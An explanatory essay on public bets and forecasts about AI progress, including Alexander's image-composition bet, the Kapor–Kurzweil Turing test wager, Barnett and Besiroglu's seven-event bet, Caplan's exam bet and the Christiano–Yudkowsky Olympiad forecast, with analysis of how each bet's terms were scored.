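Marcus's lists come from a theory about why current AI fails. In the 2022 letter he argued that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, handles common situations well because it has seen many examples of them. It has few examples of rare situations, where people fall back on reasoning, which he thought the networks lacked. A car that drives well in clear weather in Palo Alto may therefore fail in snow. More data shrinks the gaps but doesn't remove them, because there are always more unusual cases. In his 2025 predictions he named compositionality (building a whole from its parts), factuality and reasoning as weak spots he had described as early as 2001. He added that AI would presumably solve all of them someday, but that current techniques had not.

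Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that LLMs will not reach AGI without such methods. He also said that companies have quietly adopted them, for instance in Claude Code, while claiming that scale is enough.

Scott Alexander gave the best-known reply in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a company shows off a new AI, Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails, and the failures disappear in the next, larger model. Marcus offered to find, with Davis, many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day if OpenAI gave them free access. Alexander refused in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* because he also expected them to find many. He had claimed only that particular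 flaws would mostly go away with the next version. Marcus also criticized Alexander's bet on image models, which the next section covers.

Alexander and Marcus disagreed little about what would happen. Alexander could be right that models would soon pass every published example, and Marcus could still be right that a determined tester would find new failures. The offer on GPT-4 was therefore a poor test of scaling, since believers and sceptics expected the same result. Marcus's general claim that some failures will remain is also very hard to refute, because people fail at some tasks too. The pattern Alexander described does count against a stronger reading of that claim, that the examples reveal abilities larger networks can never acquire. If bigger models keep passing the examples, each new one is weaker evidence of a permanent limit.

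The task lists avoid most of this trouble because they fix the examples in advance, but they do not test how a successful system works. The bet depends only on whether AI systems "can perform" the tasks, so Marcus could lose it and keep his theory. The program that checks a formal proof is a symbolic system of the kind he recommends, so he could fairly call a success at task 10 neurosymbolic. A supporter of scaling would answer that the network learned to use the checker through more training, much as Astra came to write its own programs. The judges could provide some evidence on this by rerunning each successful system without its checkers, databases and code tools, and publishing both results.

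## The three-year bet on whether image models could follow a complex prompt

Scott Alexander's 2022 bet on image models was for only $100, but unlike Marcus's bet with Brundage, it is over. It grew out of Alexander's attempts to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, a then new OpenAI system that turned a written description, or prompt, into a picture. The pictures contained most of the things he asked for, but often in the wrong places. A prompt for a woman with a raven on her shoulder once produced a half-human, half-raven creature.

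DALL-E 2 was weak at compositionality, or building a whole from its parts. Alexander guessed that "a slightly better language model" would fix most of the mistakes, and that this might take a few months. A commenter named Vitor called this naive and offered to bet against it. He thought the mistakes showed that DALL-E 2 had no "actual internal world model", and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI.

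Alexander made a bolder forecast in the Astral Codex Ten essay explaining why he had accepted the bet. He wrote that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", and that it would solve all of these problems. This is close to the strong form of the scaling claim, applied to pictures, whereas his earlier guess about a better language model left room for changes in design.

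### The terms

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, which Alexander published in July 2025, sets out what the two men agreed. On 1 June 2025 they would take the best image model available, with Alexander choosing which, and have it draw ten pictures for each of five prompts:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
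- as digital art, a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". If the two men disagreed, Gwern would decide.

With ten attempts per prompt, even an unreliable model could win the bet. If all five prompts are equally hard, a model that gets one picture in 100 right would win less than 1% of the time, but at one in 20 it would win 32% of the time, at one in ten 77%, and at one in five 99%. Vitor was therefore betting that the best model of 2025 would still fail at such scenes almost every time.

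### Three years of scores

Alexander claimed victory after three months in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He reported that a Google employee had run the prompts through two unreleased models, PARTI and Imagen. PARTI got two prompts right, and would have had a third if an eleventh picture had counted. Imagen got three by Alexander's count. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so Alexander had changed every person to a robot, and he accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a little hat.

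After readers objected, Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his professional raters describe each picture without seeing its prompt. Nobody mentioned a bell on the llama's tail, a farmer or any lipstick. Ten raters then compared each picture with its prompt, and nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split evenly on the best llama, because some thought the bell was a globe or that the robot was holding it. They rejected the farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

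Surge AI ran the test again in January 2024, this time with five raters. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that Midjourney failed all five prompts and that DALL-E 3, released within the two years Alexander allowed, passed only two. Prediction market users had put the chance that Chen would grant Alexander a win for 2023 at 62%, and some were furious with Chen.

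| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Chen) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 (Alexander, Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | no | no | no | no (0 of 10 pictures) | no | yes |
| Cat | no | yes | yes | yes (9 of 10) | yes | yes |
| Llama | no | yes | split | no (0 of 10) | yes | yes |
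| Fox | no | no | no | no (0 of 10) | no | yes |
| Farmer | no | yes | no | yes (2 of 10) | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **0** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

Alexander tried to get Chen to confirm the December 2024 result but could not reach him, so he decided to wait for the deadline. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right, each on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

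### Why five fixed prompts still caused arguments

The bet's terms did not specify how closely a picture had to match its prompt. Surge AI's raters scored the same pictures differently from Alexander, mainly because they had no stake in the answer and some of them did not know what they were supposed to see. In Surge AI's own article, the writer concedes the difficulty and admits not noticing that the fox in one picture stands on the astronaut's hand, having expected to see it being held.

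Two of DALL-E 3's attempts at the fox show how much depended on the words "in every particular". In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut instead of being held. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but people who had not seen the prompt described its lipstick as a cherry or a tongue. The model drew every part of the scene but never all in one picture, and it scored zero.

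The wording was also ambiguous in places. "A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" can mean that the man wears the hat, and some raters read it that way. Real basketballs are usually orange, so a rater has to decide whether the ball is red enough. Gwern accepted the ball in the winning picture because the whole image had a yellow tint. One commenter thought the winning stained glass was wrong too, because the lines between the panes did not join up. Alexander would still have had three if both pictures had been rejected.

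Vitor complained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that he had learned of the 2022 victory claim by waking up to hundreds of comments about it. Alexander had not asked him first, and later apologised to well-known people but not to him. Vitor also denied ever agreeing to the robots. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander reported that Vitor had conceded the bet. Alexander also accepted that Vitor was right about his behaviour and apologised. The terms had named a judge, but this did not help in 2022 because Alexander announced the result before Vitor could disagree.

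Neither man's forecast was exactly right. Alexander had expected the problems to go away in months, but by his own count it took two and a half years to win. Vitor said that he would have won a two-year bet, which the scores support, and that he had been too pessimistic "but not by a lot". He thought the prompts had been too easy and that the real problem remained. As an example, he said he had asked Claude to add a small feature to a script, and it returned a broken script half as long. But he had called the problem AI-complete, and few people would say that ChatGPT 4o was a general AI, so either these prompts were a poor sample of the problem or the problem was easier than he thought.

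### What Marcus objected to

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, had complained that Alexander based his first victory claim on five questions, allowed ten tries at each and reported the best of several models. Marcus compared this with flipping a penny five times, getting five heads and concluding that the penny was rigged, though a fair penny gives five heads in one of every 32 such trials on average. He recommended Winoground, a 1,600-item test that asks a system to match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding plants". People score about 90%, and the models of the time did little better than chance.

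The arithmetic above supports Marcus's point about ten tries. His penny comparison is weaker, because a model that ignored word order would draw a bell on a llama's tail far less than half the time. Alexander replied that he had claimed only "some evidence", and granted that Marcus had made sensible points about how much five examples can show.

The June 2025 result was stronger evidence because ChatGPT 4o needed only one try at each of the five prompts. A model that draws such scenes correctly 55% of the time would get all five right only about one time in 20, so ChatGPT 4o's true success rate on prompts like these was probably higher than 55%.

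Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet. He objected to the first sentence of Alexander's essay, which said Alexander had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". The agreed terms don't mention this, and Marcus was right that three prompts out of five could not show mastery. He also pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and that a developer can generate extra training examples to fix any known failure without finding a general solution.

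Alexander answered in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that people had discussed the bet but nobody except an AI had made pictures for it, and that discussion alone should not teach a model to draw. In fact, Surge AI had published its raters' own drawings of robot farmers with red basketballs, but a few drawings for one prompt are unlikely to have mattered much. New prompts are better evidence. When a commenter suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, the result convinced him that leaks did not explain the win. Marcus himself found that 4o could draw a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee.

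So ChatGPT 4o had not simply memorised five answers. But Marcus also suspected that developers had trained it heavily on scenes in which one odd thing holds or wears another, and new prompts of the same type can't rule that out. Testing it requires prompts with a different kind of oddity.

Marcus did so. He asked 4o for five characters in a row on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child with a donkey in its arms, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times out of four. In the first picture the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. A few weeks earlier, Marcus, in *Image generation*, had tried other prompts on Google's Imagen 4:

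- a horse riding an astronaut, which failed four times out of four
- a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right, with the watch showing 3:20
- a stack of three blocks of given shapes and colours, with a fourth block nearby.

Imagen 4 got all of them wrong. OpenAI's models did better on some of the older examples, but still failed on the woman with the watch.

### Working memory or the pull of the usual picture

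Alexander had already described a failed prompt of his own in the victory essay. He asked 4o for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper with a particular headline, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. 4o drew the raven almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. He compared the model to a person who hears a long request once and has to keep it all in mind. He thought a model would do better, as people do, if it could plan, draw part of the picture, check the prompt and carry on.

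Alexander sees no sharp line between matching patterns and understanding. A system moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and we call it "real understanding" when its patterns are as deep as ours. On this view, any model will fail on prompts that are complicated enough, but a better model will fail only on more complicated ones. Marcus thinks the failures show that LLMs have an inherent limit.

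Working memory can explain the fox, but not why Imagen 4 drew the wrong time when asked for a watch showing 3:20, since that request is very short. Advertisements nearly always show watches at 10:10, and the models of 2025 kept drawing that time however people phrased the request. Commenters reported that models also defaulted to familiar images when asked for full wineglasses and left-handed artists. Marcus's stage characters depart from familiar images too, since almost every bear in a picture has one head and almost every bicycle has wheels. This is evidence for his explanation that the models rely on what is statistically common.

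A commenter on the victory essay asked ChatGPT to write code for a diagram of a watch showing 3:20 instead of painting one. The hands no longer stuck at 10:10, though they were still wrong. Claude's diagram, from the same request, was almost perfect. The language side of these systems evidently understood the request, so some of the failures that Marcus collected may come from weak drawing rather than a weak grasp of how parts form a whole. Other failures look more like a problem with following instructions. The Decoder's *GPT-4o makes beautiful images but fails basic reasoning tests* reports that when researchers told 4o that "left" would mean "right" and then asked for a dog on the left, it still drew the dog on the left.

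### Whether the winning model was the same, but larger

DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and adjusts the whole picture step by step until it matches the prompt. ChatGPT 4o seems instead to produce an image piece by piece, much as an LLM produces text, and to use a single network for both words and pictures, according to evidence cited by commenters on Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI has said little about the details.

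If they are right, Alexander's first guess was better than his second, because a stronger language model, closely connected to the image generator, fixed most of the problems, and the winning model was not just a larger DALL-E 2. It may even have been autoregressive, the kind of system LeCun considers doomed. The bet could not distinguish between these explanations because its terms allowed any model, however it was built. It therefore supports the weak form of the scaling claim but is very little evidence for or against the strong form. Alexander credited "simple scaling and normal progress", a phrase that could cover almost any change short of a revolution.

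### Marcus's forecast for the end of 2027

Marcus ended his reply by offering Alexander another bet. He predicted that people would still easily find counterexamples at the end of 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs". He said he had found half a dozen in less than an hour, and that the mistakes were obvious "even to a teenager".

His co-author Ernest Davis was already recording rapid progress. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) repeated 17 prompts that he had given ChatGPT in November 2024, again allowing three attempts with corrections in between. ChatGPT had failed eleven of them the first time and now failed four. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge. It still could not draw a bicycle without wheels, because it kept drawing the chain wrong, and it failed a new prompt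 for a bicycle with both pedals visible. But most of the 17 prompts had been public for years, so leaks could account for part of the improvement here as well.

Image models continued to mislabel their drawings. In 2025 Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* described a reasonable drawing of a possum with badly mislabelled body parts. In April 2026 OpenAI's new image engine drew a labelled bicycle that looked right at first sight. Marcus, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, found that it had labelled a brake as part of the frame and a gear as a brake, and that a spoke label pointed at empty space. He then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and got a rear handlebar shaped like a saddle. He admitted that the average person could not have drawn it correctly either.

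That admission matters for his forecast. In July 2025 he was finding mistakes that a teenager could see. Nine months later he was using bicycle diagrams. The saddle-shaped handlebar is easy to spot, but several of the other errors would escape anyone who doesn't know bicycles. Davis's prompts suggest a similar shift.

OpenAI released its latest image model on 4 November 2026. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) emphasises speed, animation and more precise editing, and nobody seems to have published a test of the model on Marcus's stage prompt. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. Even if 99.9% were correct, 4 million a week would be wrong, so a collection of failures is weak evidence of how common failures are.

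Marcus will probably be able to find some counterexamples at the end of 2027, because he can choose any prompt and keep adding details until the model makes a mistake. If any mistake counts, his forecast is fairly safe, but it would also hold for most human illustrators. It is much less safe if the mistakes must be ones that a teenager would notice and a competent illustrator would not make. He has not said which standard he means. He could settle the question by having someone else write the prompts after the model's release and giving the same prompts to a few illustrators.

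## Bets on the Turing test, benchmark scores and university exams

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for his forecasts about technology, bet him that one would. The test comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. Judges exchange typed messages with people and with a computer, and the computer passes if the judges can't reliably tell the computer from the people.

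The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, runs a website for bets that last years. Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) was the first. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

### Twenty-four hours of conversation

Kurzweil, in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), published the rules. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat on a committee, or can name someone to fill it, and a third member represents the middle ground. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge then chats by text with the three foils and the computer for two hours apiece, so one trial takes 24 hours of conversation. The foils and the computer may make up life stories. Afterwards each judge says whether each of the four is human and ranks them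 from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- at least two of the three judges take it for a human
- its median rank is at least as high as the median rank of two of the three foils.

Even a computer that imitates people perfectly could fail the second condition. If the judges can only guess, and each puts the four candidates in a random order, the computer would meet the condition in only 9 trials out of 16, or 56%. In those trials it would also meet the first condition, provided each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. A session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. With three trials, this computer would succeed 92% of the time if it needs only one pass, 59% if it needs two, and 18% if it needs all three. The committee will have to set the number, and its choice could decide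 the bet.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that GPT-4.5, an LLM from OpenAI, had passed a Turing test. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which one was human. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

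The 2025 test doesn't settle Kurzweil's bet. Its judges were students and paid online participants who had five minutes for each conversation. Under the bet's rules, a committee must choose the judges and hold the session itself, and each judge gets two hours with each candidate. Most people make small talk in five minutes, but two hours gives a judge time to teach the candidate an invented game, return to something it said an hour earlier, or ask it to change its mind.

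Kurzweil did not claim a win in 2014, when the organisers of a Turing test announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

The bet was still undecided in 2026. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put his chance at 60% in July 2025. That September, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave a probability of 85%. Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money, but the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one.

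A win for Kurzweil would be only modest evidence that scaling leads to general AI. Pretraining teaches LLMs to continue text as people would, which is close to what the Turing test requires. Kurzweil also expected success to come from reverse-engineering the human brain, but he would win the bet even if an LLM passed. A loss would be only weak evidence against scaling, because a computer can fail the test by outperforming people, for example by answering a hard question in two seconds.

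### Seven events

In April 2022, someone argued on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk and rationality, that there was more than a 30% chance of AI reaching "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who study trends in AI, thought this greatly exaggerated. They responded with a bet that had much more exact thresholds than Kapor's and no committee to judge it. They listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen, at even odds for 1 January 2026 and at three to one in their own favour for 1 January 2030.

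Barnett later went back over each threshold. The table gives his verdicts and what had happened by December 2026:

| Event | Barnett's later verdict | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Too easy, since guessing scores 25% and the trend pointed above 90% | Average scores far above 80%, but every subject uncertain |
| A training run with over $10^{30}$ operations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Likely if computing power kept doubling every six months | Cost probably reached, operations not |
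| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | Too easy, since about 80% of the problems were routine | Yes, in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first try | Flawed, since wrong programs could pass | Skill shown elsewhere, but score uncertain |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had assumed | Yes, in 2025 |
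| A robot that reliably washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and stacks a cabinet at near-human speed | Still looked right | Not shown |
| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Easier than he had meant | Not shown |

Two people took the offer. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 version. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version, so he needed to be at least 75% sure that two or more events would happen. Winning would earn him 33% over nearly eight years, or under 4% a year. When readers pointed out better ways to bet on a catastrophe, Helm-Burger replied that the details didn't matter, because the aim was to show that he took his beliefs seriously.

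Barnett also thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet. Taking it was still consistent with that view, since at three to one he needed only a 25% chance of winning. But he won only if no more than one of the seven events happened in time, which made his side riskier than the individual thresholds suggest. If the events were independent and equally likely, the 2026 bet was worth taking only if each had less than a 23% chance of happening in time. For the 2030 bet, the limit was 34%. These numbers change because progress in one kind of AI tends to come with progress in others, but a bettor who judged every event unlikely could still have made a losing bet.

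Some readers complained that the bet didn't test the claim that had provoked it, because someone could give dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2029 without giving two of these events a 50% chance by 2026, or a 75% chance by 2030. Barnett answered that all seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be near should find them much more likely than AGI. The writer of the original post, who had by then retracted it, expected only the MMLU and APPS events in the dangerous scenario. On this view, an AI that was very good at writing software could become dangerous while robots still couldn't handle dishes reliably.

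### How easy the thresholds were

The first threshold to look too low was the one for MATH. In June 2022, two months after the offer, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored over 50% on it. Barnett then downloaded the problems. Until then he had relied on descriptions by the people who made the test and on the hard examples that others chose to quote. Many of the problems needed only a standard formula, and Wolfram Alpha, a website that does calculations, could solve some of them. The previous best score, 6.9%, was low because it came from a version of GPT-2, already a small and old model, and nobody had fine-tuned anything larger on the problems. After reading them, Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the break-even figure in each case.

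One of his opponents argued instead that if a better method could get so much more out of existing kinds of model, those models must already have had unnoticed abilities, and Barnett should expect general AI sooner. Barnett replied that he had mostly learned that the test was easy, and had moved his forecast by only a few years. The opponent offered to bet again at the same odds on a harder test than MATH, which could have distinguished between their explanations. Barnett declined because he had been too careless the first time.

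On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnett conceded both bets, although none of the seven events had clearly happened. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in each of the 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought he could win only on a technicality. Helm-Burger accepted, on condition that he could return the money if AI progress turned out slower than he feared, and promised to spend it on AI safety research. Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December 2023. On the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that he lost because his timelines had been too long and because he hadn't noticed that he would lose if existing trends continued.

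Later results showed that he was right to concede. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a sample of 500 MATH problems. The terms exclude any model that trained on the test questions. Outsiders can't check this, and researchers have found signs that MATH questions had leaked. The Olympiad problems are new each year, and Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in 2025 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). This was the second event, and it came more than five months before the 2026 deadline.

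The other results show how much the wording matters. Aryo Gema and colleagues found in 2024 that 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. A model that knew virology perfectly might therefore score under 80%, so the event might never strictly happen, although Barnett called it easy. The APPS condition requires a score on that set of problems. In 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, which is a much better sign of skill but would not meet the condition.

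The two thresholds in the computing event are far apart. At $2 an hour per chip, $1 billion rents 200,000 chips for about 104 days. If each chip does $5 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, that comes to about $10^{27}$ operations, a thousandth of the other threshold of $10^{30}$. Developers have had clusters of that size since 2025, so one has probably spent $1 billion on a single model, though the laboratories rarely publish such figures.

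The two thresholds that survived both involve machines moving in the physical world, which fits LeCun's current distinction between symbols and physical tasks. Barnett was right about the dishes and seems to have been too hard on himself about the cars. He had wanted a human-level standard and decided that 100,000 miles was too short, because most drivers cover more in a lifetime. But the terms count as a major mistake any error that required a person to step in to prevent a gross traffic violation, a crash or a failure to arrive. Tesla's safety reports have counted crashes that happened with a driver ready to take over, so we can learn little from them about how often the driver had to intervene.

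### What losing should have changed

A reader argued that Barnett had not changed his view enough after losing the bet. The bet was meant to test the claim that dangerous AI was three to seven years away, and Barnett would have treated the claim as refuted if few of the events had happened by 2026. Because he had conceded almost three years early, the reader thought he should now accept the claim and expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett's median forecast was 2047.

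Barnett replied that the answer depended on what people meant by AGI. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years, while his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought regulation or war could delay the transformation for a long time after the software was ready. His single most likely date for it was about 2034, but the many possible delays made his median much later.

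Barnett and the reader could disagree about the same result because they differed on how hard the events were. Suppose that two or more of the events were 97% likely to happen by 2026 if short timelines were correct, and that someone gave short timelines a 30% chance. By Bayes' rule, seeing the events happen should raise that chance to 51% if they were 40% likely without short timelines, but only to 34% if they were 80% likely. The reader treated the events as hard, as Barnett had when he chose them. Barnett had since decided that they were easy, so the second figure was closer to his view.

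Barnett's criticism of the test is more credible because some of it came early. When he announced the bets in April 2022, he wrote of "a huge gap" between good benchmark scores and large economic effects, and he criticised MATH that summer, well before he conceded. His verdicts on the other thresholds are easier to doubt because he already expected to lose when he gave them. He can fairly say that the events were weak evidence of imminent AGI, but he also misjudged how soon they would happen, and he may be making the same mistake about the economy.

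The reader's date range has not yet ended. Lifland and his colleagues think AI may well beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is much closer to the reader's dates than to 2047. Even if they are right, Barnett's forecast of when human life will be transformed could still hold, because he expects a delay between AI reaching that level and the transformation.

### Caplan's midterms

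In January 2023, after agreeing to the bets he would lose but before conceding them, Barnett bet $500 against Bryan Caplan, on the opposite side from those bets. Caplan had given ChatGPT a midterm exam from his labour economics course, and it got a D. He wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria.

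By 30 January 2029 Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if it earns an A or A-minus on at least five of the six. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok, an economist, who can replace the exam with an older one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is off. Barnett paid his $500 in advance, and Caplan owes him $500 if the AI succeeds. The terms don't specify whether Caplan must also return the advance. If he doesn't, Barnett can't make a profit.

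GPT-4 came out two months later, and a reader of Caplan's blog gave it the same exam. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. An A began at 60. GPT-4 got full marks for reporting what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued. It got 3 out of 10 on whether licensing car mechanics would raise their wages, because it failed to apply supply and demand. Barnett marked GPT-4's answers himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, trying to be as strict as Caplan. He also gave it an A, though not by a wide margin.

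Caplan first suspected that the training data included his own blog post, which contained the suggested answers. Friends told him it didn't, but he checked with another exam. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* describes that exam, which was for a course he had never taught before, so no earlier version existed. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Barnett and Besiroglu's benchmarks lacked this kind of control for leaked answers.

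Some readers thought the marking was a bigger problem than leaks. Caplan took five points off an answer about universal basic income because GPT-4 had been too mild about the policy's faults and had missed that the "real point" of an experiment would be to convince believers that the policy was misguided. One reader said he was docking points for disagreeing with his politics. Another wondered whether the next AI would learn to flatter its examiner. Caplan also knows which answers come from the AI. Barnett can appeal an unfair mark to Tabarrok, but the terms don't protect Caplan from answers tailored to his views.

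Caplan had expected the AI to get a C in 2023, a B within three years, and an even mixture of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had a 50% chance of an A, the AI would get five or more As out of six only 11% of the time, so he had thought he was making a very good bet. After GPT-4's first A he wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me", and put his own chance of winning at 10% to 15%. He would have about that chance if the AI had a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

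Base rates mislead here because someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will usually be right but will miss every one that doesn't, as a reader pointed out when Caplan announced the bet. Caplan's evidence about this technology was also out of date. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, so a model that could get an A on his exam already existed when he bet that none would do so reliably by 2029.

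Caplan did not concede. That April, The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) noted that he had never lost a public bet, and a year later Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) still credited him with more than twenty bets and no losses. He also had little financial reason to concede, since he already held Barnett's money and inflation was reducing the value of what he might owe. In February 2025 the bet was still open, and traders on Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning. The exams that decide it may not take place until January 2029, but the public learned more about AI from Caplan's change of mind in 2023 than it will from the result.

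Caplan changed his mind about exams more than about the economy. One of the first commenters on his bet with Barnett said that success at school overlaps very little with the skills people use at work. Caplan has since bet Holden Karnofsky that AI will not transform the world economy by 2044.

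## Bets and criteria on mathematics and scientific discovery

In November 2021, before Barnett and Besiroglu put an Olympiad gold medal on their list, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, gave different probabilities that an AI would win one by 2025. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve six problems in total, writing full proofs.

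### A forecast with no money on it

Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, with large economic effects before it surpassed people, while Yudkowsky thought that long-standing barriers could fall abruptly and with little warning. They looked for events that one of them thought much more likely than the other did, and found few. Yudkowsky named several that fit Christiano's view better than his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the world economy doubling within four years before AI ended the world. The Olympiad was the only clear example that fit Yudkowsky's view better.

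Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024 at about 1%. His estimate for the end of 2025 was under 4%, but he raised it to 8% after looking through ten years of past papers and finding several that seemed more manageable for a machine than he remembered. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In February 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms. For Yudkowsky to win, an AI built before the contest had to win gold, under the contest's time limits, in one of the four years from 2022 to 2025. Silver or bronze would not count, because Christiano thought those much more likely.

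People often call this a bet, but neither man staked money. They staked what Christiano called epistemic credit, which he counted in bits. One bit is the credit a forecaster earns for giving an event twice the probability that a rival gave it:

$$\log_2\frac{16}{8} = 1, \qquad \log_2\frac{92}{84}\approx 0.13.$$

Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did. The payoffs are uneven because neither man expected a gold medal, and their expected gains are equal if the true chance is about 12%. Had Christiano stayed at 4%, he would have lost two bits if an AI won gold. Christiano first wrote that observers should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him after a gold medal, but he took this back when a reader objected that neither man had spent much time on the question.

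Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his beliefs, which few people in this debate have done. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to about 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, which matches the one bit he was offering.

By his own account, the forecast was a weak test of the disagreement that had led to it. Machine theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise would be little evidence about whether trends are reliable. Few people had invested in the field, so a jump there would not refute his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. He called the forecast mostly a test of one intuition about a subject he had never worked in.

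### July 2025

As the last of the four contests approached, Christiano posted more detailed rules on the Manifold page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Only complete proofs would count. The system had to exist before the contest, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would let companies grade their own proofs as long as their conclusions looked defensible. He added that progress had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Christiano, who had competed at the Olympiad in 2008, called his first guesses a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks are in one's own field.

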